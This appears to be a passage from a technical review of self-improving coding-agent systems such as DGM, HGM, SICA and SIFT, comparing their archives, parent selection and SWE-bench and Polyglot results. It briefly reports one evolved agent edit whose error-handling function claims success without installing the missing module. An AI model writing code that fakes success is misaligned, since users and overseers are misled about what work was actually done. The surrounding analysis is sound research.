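The simplest explanation is that newer models write scripts without being told to. Xu and colleagues note that bash-only agents commonly create and run Python scripts. An agent that already does this gains little from instructions to do it, and the reminders may lead it to write tools it doesn't need. *AgentSPEX* suggests more generally that an agent tuned to one model can do worse when a new model responds differently to the same instructions. Nobody has yet compared how many tools newer models write with and without the reminders, so both explanations remain guesses.

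Another reason is that capable models mostly fail by writing the wrong fix, which these tools don't address. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared failed attempts, including some by Live-SWE-agent, with the reference solutions. With GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B, Live-SWE-agent had found and edited the right functions in 58% to 68% of its failures, but its fix was wrong. A better search tool or editor would not have helped with most of those.

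Qwen3-Coder-480B, by contrast, reached the right files but did not look at enough of the relevant functions in 40% of its failures on Live-SWE-agent, compared with 11% on SWE-agent, which comes with a ready-made file viewer. The two harnesses differ in other ways, but the result suggests that letting a model write its own viewer is less effective than providing one.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave agents ready-made tools for searching, viewing and editing files, designed to add nothing that bash couldn't already do. On 65 tasks with ten attempts each, resolve rates stayed about the same, but the agents became more consistent. The estimated chance of solving the same task nine times in a row rose from 2% to 9% with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, and by much less with the other two. Weaker models therefore seem to have the most to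 gain from good tools, but GPT-5 nano's collapse shows that a weak model may be unable to make its own, as Live-SWE-agent requires.

For the strongest models, the choice of tools now makes little difference on these benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a raw bash interface with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex CLI's lead was 25% with GPT-5 but only 4% with GPT-5.4. With the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, it was still 12 to 15 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of 642 tasks, tests three models on mini-SWE-agent and two other harnesses. GLM-5.3 scored about 96% on all three, and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points. Inkling, which scored lower overall, varied by 7.5 points.

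Tools written during a task can now add little on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the 500 tasks with plain mini-SWE-agent. That left 15 unsolved, fewer than the 24 tasks that tool writing added to Sonnet 4.5's total. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

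## Reported runs of archive-based systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version of itself that can still edit code and can go back to any of them. SICA carries only one version forward, and Live-SWE-agent carries nothing from one task to the next. In DGM's main run on SWE-bench, its score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds.

### How DGM makes and stores a version

A round starts from a task that the parent version failed. The separate model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, proposes the next edit. Its input includes the log, the hidden tests, the parent's code and the fix that the parent submitted. It lists possible improvements and picks one for the parent to implement. o1 is instructed to propose something that would help with any repository, not only the one in the log.

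The agent writes the edit but does not choose it, whereas SICA's agent does both. Zhang and colleagues used o1 to choose the edit because they found it better at reasoning than the other models available, but they see no fundamental reason why the agent could not make the choice itself. The agent cannot change the rules for storing versions and choosing parents.

DGM scores each new version in stages, on 10, 60 or 200 tasks, and stores it if it can still edit code, regardless of its score. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new versions could still edit code, so about 39 of the 80 edits left the agent unable to do so.

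To choose a parent, DGM gives each stored version a weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the version's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. A version's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. The first factor rises steeply around α = 0.5, and the second shrinks as n grows.

Compare a version that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children with one that solves 30% and has none:

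50%, four children: 0.50 × 1/5 = 0.10

30%, no children: 0.12 × 1 = 0.12

DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker version, but that version would lose its advantage after one working child, which would halve its weight to 0.06. A version that scores 50% and has no children would have a weight of 0.50, so DGM mostly edits strong versions and turns to weaker ones after it has edited the strong ones several times. Broken children do not count, so a version loses no weight when its edits fail.

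### Weak versions as stepping stones

Suppose an edit replaces the agent's whole-file editor with one that changes single lines, but the prompt still describes the old editor. The score may drop until a second edit corrects the prompt. A greedy system would return to the old version after the first edit and might never try the second, leaving it stuck at a local optimum. DGM keeps the half-finished version, and a later round may complete it. Zhang and colleagues call such versions stepping stones.

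Another argument for an archive is that it lets the system try the same idea several times. Finer-grained file editing, for example, worked well in some of DGM's implementations and badly in others. This argument against greedy selection is weaker, because a greedy system can also retry an idea for as long as its best version stays the same.

Even if the dips at rounds 4 and 56 in the best agent's lineage were real, greedy selection might have reached 50% by another path. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran one variant of DGM with greedy selection and another with no archive, and both scored lower than the standard version.

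### What DGM's run achieved

The final best agent descends from the version made in round 56, so the best score must have risen at least once in the last 24 rounds. The run therefore shows no clear ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether more rounds would have brought more gains. Progress was uneven across the archive, with version 24 becoming the ancestor of a large share of the later versions.

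DGM gave itself better file viewing and an editor that replaces exact strings. It also added a procedure that attempts a task several times, uses earlier attempts when making the next one, and has a model choose the best result. The better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, as expected with several attempts per task, but some expensive versions did worse than cheap ones.

Like SICA, DGM ended up performing about as well as existing hand-written harnesses. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DGM's run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly three times as much as SICA's.

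A second set of runs used Polyglot, with o3-mini solving the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the edits. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225. Some drop in the gain is normal when a system picks the best of many versions by their scores on a small set, because the top score is partly luck. The results were fairly repeatable across three Polyglot runs, which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

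Zhang and colleagues then tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark that they had not used during the search.

| Where DGM evolved the harness | Change for the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | +40.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | +10.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% | +14.7 |
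| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% | +4.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | +1.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | +1.2 |

The harness from the SWE-bench run transferred well to Polyglot, scoring almost as high as the harness that DGM had evolved on that benchmark. The Polyglot harness more than doubled o3-mini's score but helped each Claude model solve only about three more of the 225 tasks, which is well within the noise. The last two rows suggest that much of the Polyglot gain came from making up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models did not share, although Zhang and colleagues count all of these results as evidence of general improvement.

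### HGM's pooled scores

DGM judges a version by its own score and its number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges it by how well its whole family has done. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley and his use of the term clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. HGM's estimate of a version's promise is

(tasks passed by the clade) / (tasks passed + tasks failed by the clade)

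Suppose version A passed 6 of 10 tasks and its children passed 4 of 20, while version B passed 4 of 10 and its children passed 13 of 20. HGM's estimates combine each version's results with its children's, giving 10/30 (33%) for A and 17/30 (57%) for B. HGM would therefore favor editing B, even though A scored higher itself.

To choose which version to edit, HGM draws a random number for each one from a beta distribution and picks the version with the largest number. The distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that centers near the version's estimate and narrows as results accumulate. This method, called Thompson sampling, lets HGM choose a little-tested version even when its estimate is not the highest. In the example, B would get a larger number than A more than nine times out of ten. HGM also narrows all the curves as its budget runs out, so that it explores early and concentrates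 on the best candidates later.

SICA and DGM test each new version on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created, and they finish the batch even if the version fails the first nine tasks. HGM runs one task at a time, mostly on versions that have been passing their tasks. It creates a new version only when the number of task evaluations so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing versions. This allows about 55 versions after 800 evaluations and about 220 after 8,000.

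Running tasks in parallel inflates early scores because easy tasks finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many versions pass their first ten tasks, after which their scores dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 tasks. HGM chooses the final agent by comparing pessimistic estimates of each agent's pass rate, so an agent that passed three out of three tasks would not beat one that passed 300 out of 500.

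In tests of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), the pooled score of a clade (a version and its descendants) predicted the clade's best later results better than the version's own score did. HGM also outperformed SICA and DGM on an equal budget.

### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues link HGM to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which accepts only edits it can prove useful. They define a version's true clade value as the expected score of the agent the system finally selects from that version and its descendants. Their Theorem 1 shows that a system with access to this value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

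The proof assumes a simplified setting in which the machine chooses between its current version and one new edit of it, and can never return to the version it rejects. The final agent must then descend from the version it keeps, so the machine can choose by comparing the two clade values. The theorem also assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that testing an agent never affects later tests, that each edit uses one unit of a fixed budget and that searching for proofs uses none of it.

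HGM estimates the true value, which depends on how good the eventual winner will be, by averaging the results of descendants that already exist. Giving more tasks to stronger versions brings the estimate closer to the true value, because those versions then count for more in the average, but the theorem does not bound the remaining error.

The proof also does not support using an archive. Its machine follows a single lineage and loses nothing by doing so, because it can determine which version will do better in the future. An archive is useful when a system cannot determine this and may need to reverse a bad choice.

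### HGM on the full benchmark

In HGM's largest run, Wang and colleagues gave it 8,000 task evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 mini solving the tasks. They removed the file editor from the starting agent, leaving only a command shell, and allowed up to five hours per task or edit. The score rose from 53.2% (266 tasks) to 61.4% (307 tasks). The final score was higher than that of any hand-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the official leaderboard at the time.

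An 8-point gain on 500 tasks is unlikely to be noise, although HGM chose the winner from a large archive using the same tasks, which probably inflates its score a little. HGM's starting agent was also weaker than plain mini-SWE-agent, which scored 59.8% with the same model, so about 33 of the 41 extra tasks HGM solved only brought it level with that hand-written harness.

Wang and colleagues next tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, 207 of them not in SWE-bench Verified. On those 207 tasks, it solved 40.1% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, the best hand-designed system on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard. It solved 11 more tasks than its starting agent, which is encouraging but could still be chance, and one more than SWE-agent.

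With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8% of the 207 tasks, compared with 48.3% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level agent design, but the two agents used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness design. On SWE-bench-Live Lite, which has newer tasks, the agent scored 27.0% with GPT-5.1 Codex mini, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

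The edits were of mixed quality. Wang and colleagues highlight one edit from an agent that makes several self-modifications in a single round. The edit includes a function meant to resolve errors automatically. As printed, the function detects a missing Python module, reports that it "would attempt to install" the module, and returns a success value without installing anything.

### Sharing experience between lineages

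In DGM and HGM, separate branches of the family tree don't share improvements. If one branch develops a good search tool and another a good editor, no agent has both unless one branch reinvents the other's tool. Two systems from 2026 are meant to fix this.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two versions as parents in each round and lets each see the other's past edits, along with one of its failed attempts and the test results. Each parent then edits its own code. The selection rule multiplies a version's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the most similar versions.

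The reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 71.0% over 30 rounds, at a cost of about $13,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the editing and the tasks for the first 20 rounds, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both for the last ten, so the rise combines a better harness with a better model. Plain mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.5 solves 70.6% of the 500 tasks without any evolution.

Weng and colleagues compare their 71.0% with 56.7% for their own version of DGM, which used the same models and made the same number of agents. The two percentages seem to come from different task sets, since 71.0% matches a whole number of tasks out of 500 (355) but not out of 60, and 56.7% matches one out of 60 (34) but not out of 500. Better evidence comes from the group method's third-best agent, which scored 63.3%. That fits 38 out of 60, so it probably beat DGM's best agent by four tasks on the same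 set. The group method's best agent also combined eight of the nine useful tools that Weng and colleagues identified, compared with five for DGM's best, which supports their explanation that sharing helps good ideas spread.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence behind each edit. HGM bases an edit on one failed attempt. MGM can also compare an agent's attempts at two different tasks, or compare its failure on a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. These comparisons are meant to narrow down the cause of a failure. For example, if a failed task depends on ten parts of the harness, any of them might be at fault. If a second failed task shares only three of those parts, a fault common to both failures must lie in one of the three.

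Both systems used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same starting agent and 200 task evaluations, enough for 24 edits. Liu and colleagues then ran the evolved harnesses with other models and on other benchmarks, without editing them further.

| Where the system evolved the harness | Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Verified-60 | same tasks and model | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
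| SWE-Verified-60 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-Verified-60 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot subset | same tasks and model | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot subset | SWE-bench Pro subset | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot subset | SWE-bench Multilingual subset | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

MGM leads in all six rows, but the rows are not independent because they test only two harnesses from each system. On SWE-Verified-60, MGM solved three more tasks than HGM. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger, and its agent also scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks.

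When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between lineages, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6%. This drop is large enough to suggest that learning from other lineages helps. Differences of a few points between such runs mean little, since HGM scored higher, at 77.9%, with neither kind of comparison.

The transfer to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the score by 30 points, but the starting harness was probably limiting the model's score. Guo and colleagues measured 75.2% for plain mini-SWE-agent with the same model on a larger set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, though the comparison is rough because the task sets differ.

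### Ranking edits before running them

In HGM, a new version's beta distribution is flat until the version has attempted some tasks, so careful and careless edits are treated the same at first. Two groups have tried to predict which edits are promising from the code alone.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, use a simple formula to predict an edited agent's success from its parent's solve rate and eight numbers that summarize the text of the edit. At the start of each run, they fit the formula to 96 edits they have already tested. The system then proposes eight edits at a time and tests only the one with the highest predicted success.

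Each method had twelve runs, far more than is usual in this field, and the same number of evaluations. On 100 held-out problems from HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions, GPT-4o averaged 87.0% with the new method, 85.1% with HGM's way of choosing parents and 81.2% with the starting harness. The 95% interval for the new method's lead over HGM's runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the lead may be zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods were practically tied, at 86.6% and 86.5%. On Polyglot, the new method led by 2.7 points with GPT-4o and 1.2 points with Sonnet 4.5. Single runs of the same method typically differed from their average by 2 to 5 points, which helps in judging the single-run results above.

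SIFT, the system in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), uses a language model to judge which of two versions is better from their full code. It compares each new version with up to ten strong existing ones and ranks the versions from the results. It then chooses which versions to edit next by judge ranking, benchmark ranking and how often it has already edited them. The judge's ranking lets SIFT start editing a promising version before its test results arrive. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas testing a version on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $6.

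With o3-mini solving the tasks and GPT-5.4 as the judge, SIFT's best agent scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, against 30.7% for DGM. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge, SIFT scored 29.8%. The comparison with DGM is imperfect because SIFT used GPT-5 mini to write its edits, and its judge was far stronger than any model DGM used. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT scored 31.1% or 32.0%, depending on the judge, against 30.5% for HGM, a lead of one to three tasks.

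One of SIFT's runs also included a stepping stone. The judge ranked one version highest even though it had scored lower than several others, and a child of that version achieved the best score of the run.

Fu and colleagues tested SIFT on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using GPT-5 mini to solve them. SIFT ran its search on 50 of the tasks. The researchers then ran selected agents three times on all 89.

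| Agent | Score during the search | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Best score, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Best score, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The two agents with the best search scores had each apparently improved by 10 points, but both gains disappeared on retesting. The judge's first choice had scored one task lower during the search but was the only real improvement of the three. The main new feature of one high-scoring agent was a tool for checking its own work, but the judge pointed out from the code that the tool was off by default.

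## Experiments that remove or narrow the archive

DGM and SICA differ in their starting agents, benchmarks and how they choose edits, so we can learn little about archives by comparing their scores. An ablation is a more direct test because it removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations of DGM with the same starting agent and models as the full system.

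The latest-only variant always edits the newest version that can still edit code, and the greedy variant, which imitates SICA, always edits the best version so far. The fixed-editor variant keeps the archive and DGM's usual parent selection, but the starting agent makes every edit, so improvements to the agent never improve the editing.

| Variant | Version edited next | Editor | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New versions that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
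|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | random, favoring strong versions with few working children | the version itself | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Greedy | best so far | the version itself | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| Latest-only | latest working version | the version itself | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed editor | as in full DGM | starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

The latest-only variant finished 27 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 24 points behind on Polyglot. The greedy variant, which can return to its best version, recovered about 17 of those points on SWE-bench and 16 on Polyglot. It still trailed the full system, which also branches from weaker versions, by 10 and 8 points. So most of the loss comes from being unable to return to the best version, and a smaller part comes from never building on weaker ones. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger than for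 the second.

### The flat curve of the latest-only variant

Over 80 rounds, the latest-only variant's best score on SWE-bench rose only from 20% to 23.3%, according to a reanalysis of DGM's public logs, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026). That is a rise from 12 to 14 of 60 tasks, and the 23.0% in the table is presumably the same result. On Polyglot, the variant started and finished at 14%.

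Zhang and colleagues explain that a bad edit makes later improvements harder. Suppose an edit leaves the agent with a file viewer that cuts off long files without warning. The agent can still fix short files, so the new version passes the check and replaces its parent. Every later edit then depends on the faulty viewer, including any attempt to repair it, so more edits fail. Consistent with this explanation, only 26 of the 80 edits produced a version that could still edit code, compared with 41 in the full system.

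Weng and colleagues measured how long such damage lasts by inserting bugs into an agent's harness. Over five trials, an agent working alone needed an average of 5.0 rounds to repair the bug. When it could also learn from a bug-free relative, it needed 1.4. But five rounds is short for a run of 80, so an occasional bug of this kind would not keep a curve flat for the whole run.

Judging by the logs, a more basic problem was that the average edit hardly helped. In the latest-only run, working edits changed the score by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, or about two tasks. The run never produced a version much better than the starting agent, so it had no large gain to lose.

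Even in the full system, the average gain per working edit was only 1.1 points. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. Edits were also no more likely to fix the failures that had prompted them than to fix other failures. Across the six logged runs, 12 of 145 edits fixed the task that prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. With such edits, a system improves mainly by keeping the good ones and abandoning the bad ones. Greedy selection can do that without branching from weak versions, but the latest-only variant cannot do it at all.

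To test whether selection alone could explain the results, He simulated the runs with edits that had no effect on average, using each run's measured variation, noise and share of working versions. The median best score was 51% for the simulated full system, compared with an actual 50%, and 24% for the simulated latest-only system, compared with an actual 23%. Because the inputs came from the same runs, the match shows only that selection could have produced these curves. The latest-only simulation also assumes that no edit in that run had any real effect, so it can't explain why those edits changed so little. Accumulated damage to the agent's editing ability may be part of the reason.

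### How firm is the ten-point gap?

The greedy result matters more for SICA, but it is much less certain. The full system's 50.0% comes from 200 tasks. The greedy variant's 39.7% matches no whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200, though it would fit 23 out of 58 or 79 out of 199 if one or two tasks gave no result. The standard error of the gap depends heavily on whether the greedy variant was tested on about 60 tasks or about 200.

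| Tasks behind the two scores | Standard error of the gap | Gap of 10.3 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 9.0 points | 1.1 |
| 200 and 60 | 7.2 points | 1.4 |
| 200 and 200 | 4.9 points | 2.1 |

By the two-standard-error rule of thumb, the gap is distinguishable from noise only if both scores come from about 200 tasks, and then barely. The latest-only variant's 27-point gap is about four standard errors, even if its score comes from only 60 tasks. On Polyglot, all four scores are consistent with a 50-task test, and the full system leads the greedy variant by only four tasks.

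The true error is probably somewhat smaller, because the variants attempted overlapping tasks. However, each SWE-bench score comes from a single run, and the calculations leave out the variation between runs, which is a larger source of uncertainty. A second run would make different edits and might reach a different score. In 90% of He's simulated runs of the full system, the best score fell between 37% and 65%. The greedy variant's 39.7% and the fixed-editor variant's 39.0% are near the bottom of that range, so an unlucky run of the full system could have scored as low.

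Only the full system on Polyglot has repeated runs. They average 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. Assuming greedy runs vary equally, a t-test comparing these runs with a greedy score of 30% gives a p-value of about 0.06. The greedy score would look clearly worse if the standard deviation were exact, but three runs give a poor estimate of it, and the t-test allows for this.

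Results varied more for a later system from some of the same researchers. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended DGM so that the agent can also rewrite the procedure that decides what to edit. Over five runs on the same Polyglot tasks, it reached a median of 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 38%. An archive-based system can therefore finish with about the same score as the greedy variant.

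It is also unclear whether the greedy variant had plateaued at 39.7% or was still improving when its run ended. Zhang and colleagues published its final scores but no curve, and the logs that He analyzed cover only the other three versions of DGM.

The variants also had unequal budgets. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the latest-only and fixed-editor runs cost about $10,000 each, partly because the full system produced more working versions to test and DGM spends more on testing its stronger versions. Another $12,000 would probably have done little for the latest-only variant, whose curve was flat, but the comparison overstates the archive's advantage if the variants are judged by what they achieved for the money.

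Even a firm result for the greedy variant would not show where SICA stops improving. The variant lacks SICA's starting agent, its overseer and the utility function that probably let SICA build on versions whose SWE-bench scores had fallen. The variant also gets its ideas for edits from a separate model, as the full DGM does.

### Better coders and better editors

Greedy selection assumes that the best coder is also the best editor, and the fixed-editor variant gives some evidence on this assumption. The variant improved early, then leveled off and finished 11 points behind the full system. Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement is essential for continued progress.

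He's analysis suggests, more narrowly, that self-editing made edits more reliable over the run without improving the ideas behind them. In the full SWE-bench run, the share of self-edits that produced a working version rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second. With the fixed editor, it fell from 42% to 23%, perhaps because the starting agent was editing code increasingly different from its own. But higher-scoring versions did not make edits that raised the score by more. That is unsurprising in DGM, where a separate model supplies the ideas.

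*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption more directly. It used the same procedure to produce new versions of existing agents from four pools. The highest-scoring agent did not give the largest average improvement in any of the pools.

This is evidence against relying on the top score, but four pools are too few to show that scores are useless. If each pool had five agents and scores were unrelated to the final ranking, the top scorer would miss first place in all four pools about 41% of the time. The top scorer could also have come second every time, and greedy selection would then lose little.

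The same study suggests why a single score can mislead. It compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting agents on banking and command-line tasks, running each task eight times. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting agent never solved and lost others that the starting agent had solved at least once. In one case, the average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though the agent lost ten tasks. A version with a lower score may therefore have abilities that the highest-scoring version lacks. Wang and colleagues also found that stricter rules for admitting new versions can discard useful alternatives.

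### Later tests of latest-only editing

*Hyperagents* repeated the latest-only ablation, with five runs per method, on two kinds of task very different from bug fixing. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes reward functions, which are formulas that score a simulated robot's behavior during training.

| Method | Paper review, median (95% interval) | Robot rewards, median (95% interval) |
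|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Latest-only | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Fixed editor | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

The full system's lead over the latest-only variant is statistically significant on both tasks, so this is better evidence than a pair of single runs. However, the zeros exaggerate the difference in ability. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and most latest-only runs never fixed this. The top of the interval, 0.560, suggests that at least one run did and then performed fairly well. Success seems less reliable without an archive, but it is still possible. *Hyperagents* has no greedy variant among its main baselines, so it does not test the smaller part of DGM's gap.

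Results on coding tasks differ with newer models. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) adapted DGM's starting agent and compared two ways of revising it ten times. Linear search always revises the latest version, while archive search chooses among all earlier versions. Both used ten SWE-bench tasks to score each version and pick the final agent, which the researchers then tested on other tasks.

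| Models and test | Tasks | Starting agent | Linear search | Archive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 110 | 76.4% | 77.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Verified | 110 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 70.0% |

Linear search did better in three rows and archive search in one. Over all four rows, each solved 255 of 340 tasks, compared with 247 for the starting agent. Both methods improved on the starting agent so little that there was not much room for a difference between them. Ten tasks also give a very rough score, so archive search had little information for choosing which version to edit. Linear search could also pick its best version at the end, so a late bad edit could not ruin the final result.

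The researchers' own system, SelfSearch, doesn't have that protection. It runs two lineages side by side, each always continuing from its latest version, and it doesn't use benchmark scores to guide or select edits. Instead, the agents learn from records of how both lineages carried out their previous edits. After ten rounds, Yang and colleagues tested each lineage's final agent on three benchmarks with each of two model families. Ten of the twelve scores were higher than the starting agent's, one was the same and one was lower. Most of the gains were small, but DGM's latest-only variant had gained only two tasks in 80 rounds.

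Newer models may make better edits. If the average edit helps, a system can keep every working version and still improve, whereas one using DGM's older models needed selection. The shorter runs could also explain the difference, since bad edits have less time to accumulate over ten rounds than over 80.

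## Comparisons on the same tasks and models

Wang and colleagues, who built HGM, compared whole systems instead of ablations. They started SICA, DGM and HGM from the same agent, taken from DGM's published code. That agent solved 24 of the 60 tasks in SWE-Verified-60, and each system had up to 800 task evaluations to improve it. GPT-5 wrote the edits and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large Qwen3-Coder model wrote the edits and a small one solved the tasks.

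| System | SWE-Verified-60 | Tasks solved | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | Tasks solved | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 of 60 | – | 20.3% | 12 of 59 | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 of 60 | did not finish | 25.4% | 15 of 59 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 32 of 60 | 1,231 | 27.1% | 16 of 59 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 34 of 60 | 517 | 30.5% | 18 of 59 | 347 |

The Polyglot task counts are inferred from the percentages, which fit a set of 59 tasks.

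HGM, DGM and SICA all improved the agent and finished in that order on both benchmarks, but the gaps are small. HGM beat SICA by four tasks on SWE-Verified-60 and three on Polyglot. Suppose the final agents of SICA and HGM had different results on 13 of the 60 tasks, about as many as a typical DGM edit changes. If each difference were equally likely to favor either agent, the gap would have a standard deviation of 3.6 tasks, so a four-task lead would be unremarkable. The repeated order adds only a little evidence, because if the three systems were equally good, HGM would still come first on both benchmarks one time in nine, and DGM would beat SICA on both one time in four.

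The comparison between SICA and DGM is the most relevant one for judging how much an archive helps. DGM led by two tasks on one benchmark and one task on the other. On Polyglot, SICA used less than a quarter of DGM's CPU time.

HGM's low CPU time comes partly from its scheduling and partly from its choice of parents. HGM gives each processor a new edit or test as soon as it finishes the last one, whereas SICA and DGM alternate between making a version and testing it.

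SICA and HGM had the same budget of 800 task evaluations, but HGM could try more edits. SICA tests every version on the whole task set, so it could test only about 13 versions, while HGM's rule for creating versions allows about 55. Trying many edits and testing most of them briefly is part of HGM's design, so this is a legitimate advantage, but it means HGM's lead can't be attributed to parent selection alone.

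### SICA's run after 360 evaluations

SICA did not use its full budget on SWE-Verified-60. After 360 evaluations, its requests to the model during self-editing repeatedly exceeded the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. Wang and colleagues list its running time as an "infinite loop".

At 60 tasks per version, SICA's 360 evaluations cover six versions, probably the starting agent and five edits. Its 50.0% is therefore the best score from a handful of edits and does not show where the system would have stopped improving. In the original run by Robeyns and colleagues, the best SWE-bench score was 38% after five edits and later reached 53%. The shortened run was also fairly productive. SICA gained six tasks on 45% of the budget, while HGM gained ten on all of it.

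The failure may have come from combining SICA's procedure with another system's agent. SICA's editing agent works from the history of all earlier versions, and SICA's original agent had sub-agents to condense that history. The starting agent in this comparison was a single loop with a file editor and a command shell, so it could not shorten its context this way. Wang and colleagues do not say whether this was the cause, although SICA did complete its Polyglot run with a similar agent.

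The comparison also seems to use a different selection rule from the original SICA. Wang and colleagues define an agent's utility as its average success on the tasks and describe SICA as choosing the best-performing version, whereas the original formula gave half its weight to cost and speed. If so, the comparison is a less faithful test of SICA, though it tests greedy selection for benchmark score more cleanly than the original run did.

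### How well a score predicts the best descendant

Greedy selection works well if the version with the highest score also tends to have the best descendants. Wang and colleagues checked this on the family trees from the three systems. For each version with descendants, they set a target equal to the highest score among those descendants. If a version solved 45% of its tasks and its best descendant solved 55%, its target was 55%. They then calculated the correlation between these targets and the measure each system uses to choose parents. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

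SICA and DGM used a version's own score as the guide, while HGM used the pooled score of the version's descendants. Wang and colleagues left out the version's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that the prediction would not include the result being predicted.

| Family tree | Guide | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
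|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's | own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM's | own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM's | pooled score of descendants | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more task evaluations. SICA's weighted and unweighted figures are identical, as expected when every version attempts the same number of tasks.

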